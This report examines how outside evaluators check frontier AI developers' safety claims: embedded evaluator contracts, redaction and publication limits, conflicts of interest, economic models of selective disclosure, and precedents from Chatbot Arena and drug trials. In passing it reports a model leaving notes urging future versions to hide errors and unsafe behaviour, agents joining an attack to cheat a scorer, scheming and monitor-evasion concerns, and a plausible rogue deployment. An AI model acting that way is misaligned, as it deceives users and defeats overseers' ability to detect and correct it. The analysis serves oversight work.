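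TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cyber test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI told Fortune that it was looking into reversing the change to Sol's score and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

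The comparison showed that figures had changed, but not which ones were right. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The gap between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be chance, but 110 answers on a 5,000-question test, which would need an explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, told Fortune that scores often shift in the hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure.

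No outsider's competing technical argument stopped a release in the cases covered here. Several were published on launch day or later, too late to stop one. OpenAI cited its own standards when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Case | Outsider's access | Finding | Developer's reply | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra | Its own games and scoring rule | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | OpenAI prefers the settings its products use | ARC Prize reports both scores; no change by OpenAI |
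| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, none of them robust | OpenAI approved the report | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on each other's models | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Frequent refusals by Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse | OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved | None credited to the tests |
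| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report | Unredacted report and private answers | Low risk, but weak evidence on two major points | Anthropic explained some points privately | METR withdrew or softened objections; no change to the release |
| METR on Anthropic's automated research section | Survey questions and private answers | Conclusion right, evidence inadequate | Anthropic acknowledged privately that one employee had answered a different question | METR expected a corrected document |
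| METR on four companies' internal models | Internal models and non-public information | A minimal rogue deployment was plausible | None in METR's summaries | A second assessment |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts and nine interviews, but no queries to the main model | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how to cheat the scorer | OpenAI published its own report | Informed OpenAI's report; no change to safeguards credited to it |
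| Fortune on OpenAI's announcement, as told by TNW | Archived public pages | Five figures changed after publication | OpenAI said that scores vary | OpenAI considered reversing one change |

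## Can evaluators working inside a company contradict it in public?

Evaluators working inside a company can contradict it in public, but how far depends on the contract. METR may publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Apollo Research may also publish unfavourable conclusions about OpenAI, but OpenAI can have the supporting evidence removed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. The companies announced these arrangements in October and November 2026, after promising more in September.

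### From the September pledges to the contracts

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Within days, OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

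On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In this voluntary, one-page document, the signatories promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep this promise on much weaker terms than Amodei and Altman had described.

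OpenAI has since relied on the weaker promise. When it announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to IT Pro. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the agreements and thought the evaluators were well chosen, but concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

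Anthropic moved faster, naming Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. The two companies had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work.

### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Before these agreements, most outside testers saw a model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo wants to start much earlier. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. On 1 October it set out four claims that every safety case must make about scheming and called for "persistent, deep access" to verify them, as a notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts it. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI:

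1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A tester with only the final checkpoint can examine the second claim and part of the fourth. Examining the first requires the training data, the rewards and the model's behaviour at earlier checkpoints. Examining the third requires records of how the developer's staff used the model, and any damage from that use may have happened before the final checkpoint existed.

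According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If a model like that behaves well at the end of training, the developer may have removed the habit or taught the model to conceal it. The final checkpoint alone may not show which. Someone who can compare earlier checkpoints and see what the developer changed between them has a better chance of finding out.

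Outsiders may still misunderstand what they see. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could feasibly learn. But it argues that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an evaluator can develop those skills by working with several developers. This only works if outside reviews of training become normal. Apollo also suggests that an evaluator could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. That would protect the developer's secrets, but everyone else would have to take the evaluator's word.

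### Five conditions and a checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, with Transluce's head of governance as its chair. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, it published an open letter on the terms that embedded evaluators need. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was among the more than 100 people who first signed it, and the number had passed 200 by October. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

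1. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator should have full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on its findings.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact evidence only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
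4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

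The letter is partly a statement of what evaluators want for themselves, but its third condition would also help critics outside the company by giving them evidence to check.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of more detailed terms. Among other conditions, AEF-1 requires that the company providing the system has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

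### What the companies agreed to

The table compares the letter with the three agreements whose terms are best known. METR's terms at Anthropic come from NDTV, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Apollo's terms come from its own statements, as reported by thezvi and UA.News. Most of Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

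| Term | The letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of senior risk assessment staff | Roughly like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and intermediate checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents |
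| Contact with staff | Candid, one-to-one | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | None that depends on findings | None | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Evaluator's own team | Must disclose and reduce conflicts of interest | Six people, kept apart from METR's other work with Anthropic | Six people | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
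| Redaction | Narrow grounds and a time limit | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Direct access to the board | METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee, or the committee directly |
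| Duration | No minimum | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter. The largest gap is the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds because METR's staff may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Many questions about risk don't depend on architecture, but it does affect, for example, how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and so how far anyone can rely on its chain of thought.

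Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable.

METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample checkpoints, the monitors' reports of misalignment, and records of the model's behaviour in training and evaluation. Within those limits, it chooses what to investigate. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was based on a preliminary agreement in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the alignment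 assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones is critical of the arrangement and discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will monitor training runs, help debug them and work on alignment. It will also publish what it learns, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but critics should not expect its work to serve as an audit.

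OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment, and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assignments covers whether a released model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they don't help critics challenge OpenAI's claims about that risk. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the weapons chapter of one Risk Report, and Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing.

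### Talking to the staff

The rules on talking to a company's employees are important because employees can tell evaluators what its documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees. She adds that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

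Apollo's rules are the best documented. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot quietly report a problem through Apollo. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo has no access to the logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as facts, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report when Apollo has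 no other evidence for it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees has made these conversations more sensitive. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported the dismissals in October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators. A spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

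The two accounts may describe the same events, since a message to an evaluator can also break a confidentiality policy. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs have a reason to say less. The forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but its fourth condition does not mention the employees who talk to them.

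### Who controls what evaluators publish

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another account suggested that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

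Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It would let evaluators it already knew control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

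Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a newcomer's report is editorial control. The company has since turned this distinction into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom once its review is finished. A trial period is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can protect secrets, but it also gives a newcomer a reason to please the company. Nothing suggests SecureBio has softened its findings.

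Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results on that model. If it finds that the model deceives its users, for example, it must leave this out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so people with oversight of the company will know about the finding, but outsiders will not be able to use it to contest the model's release.

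Transluce may, however, report which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it reports that it asked for all the transcripts behind an evaluation and received only a selection, readers will know that its conclusion doesn't cover the whole set, and they will know which records to ask for.

Suppose Apollo concludes that part of a training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, but OpenAI redacts the reward data and transcripts. Critics would still know that a qualified outsider had seen the evidence and rejected one of OpenAI's safety claims. That would give them good reason to demand an explanation from the company or its board, and perhaps to ask for a delay until someone else has examined the evidence.

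Apollo's finding is much less useful for building a rival technical case, because a critic without the underlying evidence cannot tell whether the problem affected three tasks or 3,000, or whether later training corrected it. If OpenAI replies that Apollo misread the rewards, the critic cannot judge who is right. It therefore matters a great deal how much Apollo can say about the missing evidence. "We examined every task of this type" supports a stronger conclusion than "we examined a sample", and neither statement reveals how OpenAI trains its models.

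This problem has already come up with METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, a project separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates and that its team had some disagreements. Readers therefore cannot see how much the estimate would change under different assumptions. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the full evidence would increase the risk METR was measuring.

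### Who pays, and who decides on the next invitation

Payment is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small organisations that could come to depend on the companies they assess. Their example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. They also mention research in which such incentives pushed financial auditors' findings towards what management wanted.

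METR and Transluce avoid the most direct version of this problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR, which also takes no payment for its assessments, is funded by donations, according to Scripps News. But METR still benefits from the free access that companies give it, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

The commercial companies need closer scrutiny. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore has ties to both Anthropic, where it now works, and Anthropic's main rival. Accenture, a large consulting business, owns Faculty, so readers of Faculty's reports will want to know what other work Accenture does for Anthropic.

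Donations can also tie evaluators to AI companies less directly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced money and staff between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. He describes billionaires who invest in those companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies had similar links to a group that assessed them. He applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

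Bak-Coleman's map shows that the field is closely connected, but it doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence despite these connections. Some of the overlap is hard to avoid, since much of the expertise in testing frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Disclosure is still important because readers cannot apply METR's test to ties they don't know about.

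People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. On 3 December Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, replied that the standard was full of loopholes:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months.
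- The clause on control covers the company under evaluation but not its competitors. Evaluators would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the clause would not bar the competitor from controlling them. Two American heart associations let panel members with a tie to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.
- The standard does not deal adequately with family and friends, donors' stakes in AI companies, or an evaluator's hope of future access.

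He gives two examples of the first gap. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not show the earlier job.

The criticism of the checklist is convincing, and adding a question about the past four years would fix much of the problem. But the evaluators did not necessarily hide these ties. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the job discussions, so METR revealed more than the checklist required. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens Transluce's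 staff for conflicts, but this gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it.

Under all of these rules, evaluators still depend on developers to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their report on the Hugging Face incident that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by their findings, but their disclosure is direct evidence that the wish to keep access open can affect a report even when nobody has paid for it.

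A reluctant evaluator's approval can deserve less weight than a frank one's, even when its criticism deserves as much. Suppose developers make 100 safety claims, 20 of which are wrong. A frank evaluator disputes 16 of the wrong claims and, by mistake, eight of the 80 correct ones. A reluctant evaluator disputes half as many of each, eight and four. In both cases, two-thirds of the disputed claims are wrong. But 12 of the 88 claims that the reluctant evaluator accepts are wrong, or about 14%, compared with four of the 76 that the frank evaluator accepts, or about 5%.

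OpenAI defends its terms by saying that embedded evaluation is new and has no established standards. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors are getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. The planned follow-up with Transluce supports the idea that these are first steps, although the two sides have not yet settled its details.

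Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to close the same gap in knowledge, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or decline to have them back, while METR and every other evaluator in these programmes were invited by the company they evaluate.

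## What happens when only the developer holds the evidence?

A developer that picks its own evaluators can also withhold test results from all of them. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, and their first answer was reassuring. They asked what buyers should conclude when a seller knows the quality of its product but doesn't disclose it.

### Why silence should look suspicious

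*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that sellers should not benefit from hiding information about quality. Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows how safe it is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The public knows that every developer has a result and can verify any result a developer publishes.

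If all the developers kept quiet, the public would assume that each model had the average safety, 0.5. A developer whose model scored 0.8 would lose by this, so it would publish, and so would every other developer with a score above 0.5. The developers still silent would then average 0.25, which gives those above 0.25 a reason to publish. The same reasoning applies at 0.125 and continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need to force developers to publish, because the public could assume that any silent developer had the worst score.

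The unravelling argument assumes that publishing has no downside. Developers sometimes stay silent to protect hazardous details or trade secrets, so their silence is weaker evidence of bad results. But developers can also get away with silence when publishing has no downside.

### When nobody knows whether evidence exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. A single safety score is similar to these facts, since it may change what people think of a model without helping a competitor build one.

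A version of Dye's model for AI developers needs these assumptions:

- A model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and evidence, if it exists, reveals the exact value.
- Evidence exists half the time, however safe the model is.
- A developer can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and a developer without evidence can't prove that it has none.
- Publishing is free, and the developer wants the public to think its model is as safe as possible.
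- The public knows all this and draws the right conclusions.

The developer publishes results above a cut-off *t* and hides those below it. At the cut-off, the developer must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so *t* must equal the level of safety the public assumes when nothing is published.

Silence can have two causes. With probability ½ there is no evidence, and the model's average safety is ½. With probability ½ × *t* there is evidence below the cut-off, and the average safety is *t*/2. The average over all silent developers is therefore

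*t* = (½ × ½ + ½*t* × ½*t*) / (½ + ½*t*)

which simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0. The solution is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The developer hides any result below 0.41, and hidden evidence exists in ½ × 0.41, or about 21%, of all cases.

The public rates every silent developer's model at 0.41. This overrates models with hidden results, which average only 0.21. It underrates models without evidence, which average 0.5, because other developers are hiding results.

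Making evidence more common doesn't necessarily reduce how often developers hide it. If evidence exists with probability *p*, the share of cases with hidden evidence is √(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*). This is about 21% when *p* is 0.5, peaks at 25% when *p* is 0.75, and is still about 22% when *p* is 0.9. Even when evidence exists 99% of the time, developers hide it in 9% of cases, because a small doubt about whether a test took place is enough to let them stay silent.

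A developer could let the public check whether any results are missing by publishing a list of its planned tests before running them. If the result of a listed test never appeared, the public would know that the developer had either abandoned the test or hidden the result, and could ask which. The list would not need to include any dangerous test questions. It would have to be complete, though, because the developer could still hide any test it had not listed.

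### Adding a rival

Now suppose that a rival looks for the same evidence and finds it half the time when it exists. The rival publishes any bad result it finds, and the developer must choose before it knows what the rival has. Hiding a bad result now succeeds only half the time, so the probability of evidence that stays hidden falls to ¼ × *t*. The equation becomes

*t* = (½ × ½ + ¼*t* × ½*t*) / (½ + ¼*t*)

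or *t*² + 4*t* − 2 = 0, which gives *t* = √6 − 2, or about 0.45.

| | Developer alone | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hides results below | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Cases in which it tries to hide evidence | 21% | 22% |
| Cases in which evidence stays hidden | 21% | 11% |
| Silences that conceal evidence | 29% | 18% |

The developer hides slightly more than before. Silence looks more innocent when a rival has searched and found nothing, so the developer gains more from it. But the rival exposes half of what the developer tries to hide, and the public ends up much better informed.

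This rival never makes mistakes, so the figures above describe an unusually good one. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a company whose investors also hear outside news that may be false. In that model, no equilibrium has managers following a fixed rule like "publish everything above 0.45". A real rival may also hesitate to publish if it depends on the developer for access, which would have the same effect as finding less.

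Other assumptions fit AI poorly too. Investors lose money when they misread a company's silence, while most people who hear about a new model have no particular reason to wonder which results are missing. Developers also choose which tests to run and may avoid any they expect to go badly.

### Why one investigator isn't enough

Dye took the existence of evidence as given, but somebody has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single investigator who looks for evidence on both sides of a question with two investigators who each argue for one side. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the decision-maker can't see how hard the investigators searched and can reward them only according to the final decision.

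Suppose a board plans a limited release of a model. It would release the model more widely if it received evidence of safety, and withhold it if it received evidence of danger. If it receives both or neither, it keeps to the plan. Each search for either kind of evidence costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of success. The board pays only when the evidence changes its plan, because otherwise it might pay people who hadn't searched.

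A single investigator who searches one side has a 40% chance of payment. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, the probability of finding evidence on exactly one side (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the second search may succeed and cancel the effect of the first. The second search costs $10,000 and adds eight percentage points, so the investigator will do it only for a reward of at least $125,000 ($10,000 / 0.08). At that reward, the board pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise the chance of payment, and no reward of this kind would get the investigator to do it.

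Two opposed investigators don't have this problem. Each wins if they find evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A reward of about $41,700 is enough to cover each investigator's search cost on average, and the board pays an average of $20,000, which is what the two searches cost.

The investigator in this example was neutral and still had little reason to look at both sides. A developer usually earns more if the release goes ahead, so evidence of danger costs it money. It may search anyway because it fears lawsuits or a scandal, or because its staff care about safety. OpenAI's tests did find enough to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical". But a developer's commercial incentives give it less reason than a critic has to keep looking for more possible dangers.

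Opposed parties do better when their rewards depend on the decision, when both sides have access to the evidence, and when the decision-maker can judge what they find. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones even when agents can be paid directly for information.

Rivalry has drawbacks. If both sides run the 500-novice trial that the critic designed earlier, they need 1,000 novices in total, although the second trial also checks the first. The evidence will be partisan, because a critic who profits from finding danger has little reason to publish reassuring results. And if one side has far more money or access than the other, the board will hear a lopsided argument that looks fair.

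### Five chances to pass

Either side can mislead the public without publishing a false number. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, and the developer runs five such tests independently and publishes only a passing result. The probability that the unsafe model fails all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

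Suppose also that a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and that, before any test, the public thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the developer ran one test and the model passed, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the developer ran five tests and published only the best result, a pass, the chance is 0.67 / (0.67 + 1), or 40%. The published result is the same in both cases, so readers need to know how many tests the developer ran to interpret it.

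The calculation exaggerates the problem if the tests overlap. If all five tests always gave the same answer, the unsafe model's chance of a pass would stay at 20%. Real tests of one model probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence. By the same arithmetic, if five independent tests each have a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, a critic has a 67% chance of finding at least one alarm to publish.

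A "test" here can be any choice that changes the result, such as the prompt, the checkpoint or the scoring rule. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single set of runs.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, gave researchers a rare view of selective testing. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

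Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate ranking for vision models. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

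Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure how much its score would vary by chance. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a company that can choose between the two scores will choose the higher one. If 27 identical models had scores this noisy, the highest would be a little over 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

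The paper is less clear about its simulations. It gives the advantage as about 100 points for 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, although more versions should increase the advantage. The real experiments are better evidence, but they involved only two pairs of models.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. An AI model, rather than human voters, judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain on the site itself could be different.

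LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. It said it publishes scores only for models that companies release, not the highest score they got in testing. It also said that any company could submit models, and that a company that chose to test fewer had not been treated unfairly. It called the simulation flawed because a company that picks the version users like best is picking a better model.

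LMArena has a point when the versions differ in quality. Fresh votes after the release would also gradually correct a score that was high by luck. However, LMArena didn't address the identical models in its reply, where there was no better version to pick. Its rule about released models had also failed in practice. The Llama 4 score that Meta advertised came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and tightened its own policy.

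Several of the researchers behind the paper work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began investigating because one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests. A competitor with a grievance and partial access to the data found what ordinary users had missed, much as one would expect from Dewatripont and Tirole's argument.

### What the drug trials showed

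Medicine has better evidence on selective reporting because researchers have sometimes obtained the complete set of trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, studied 12 antidepressants. Drug companies had registered 74 trials of these drugs, with 12,564 patients, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers compared the FDA's own reviews of the trials with what had appeared in journals:

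| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat a placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

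Researchers took years to get the evidence on Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug made by Roche. *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser, Wat and colleagues, 2003) pooled ten trials and reported that the drug more than halved hospital admissions. Most of those trials had never been published in full. Governments stockpiled the drug, partly because they hoped it would prevent serious complications.

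In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, relied on an analysis of Tamiflu trials that its reviewers had not seen. Cochrane asked Roche, the drug's maker, for the full trial reports and received them in 2013. *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza in Healthy Adults and Children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then reviewed 20 Tamiflu trials with more than 9,600 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, and about one extra patient vomited for every 22 treated.

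The full reports also showed how the trials had counted pneumonia. Tamiflu appeared to prevent it in trials that relied on unverified reports of pneumonia, but the effect was not significant in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. The journal articles did not include enough information for readers to notice this.

Full access didn't end the argument, but after 2013 the two sides could at least argue about which patients to count. *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) analysed patient data from Roche's trials and again found fewer hospital admissions among treated patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% against 1.7%. Roche had given money to the foundation that paid for the study. Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza.

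These cases show how badly selective reporting can distort a body of evidence, but they don't show how often AI developers report selectively. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them, but frontier developers publish no such list of their tests.

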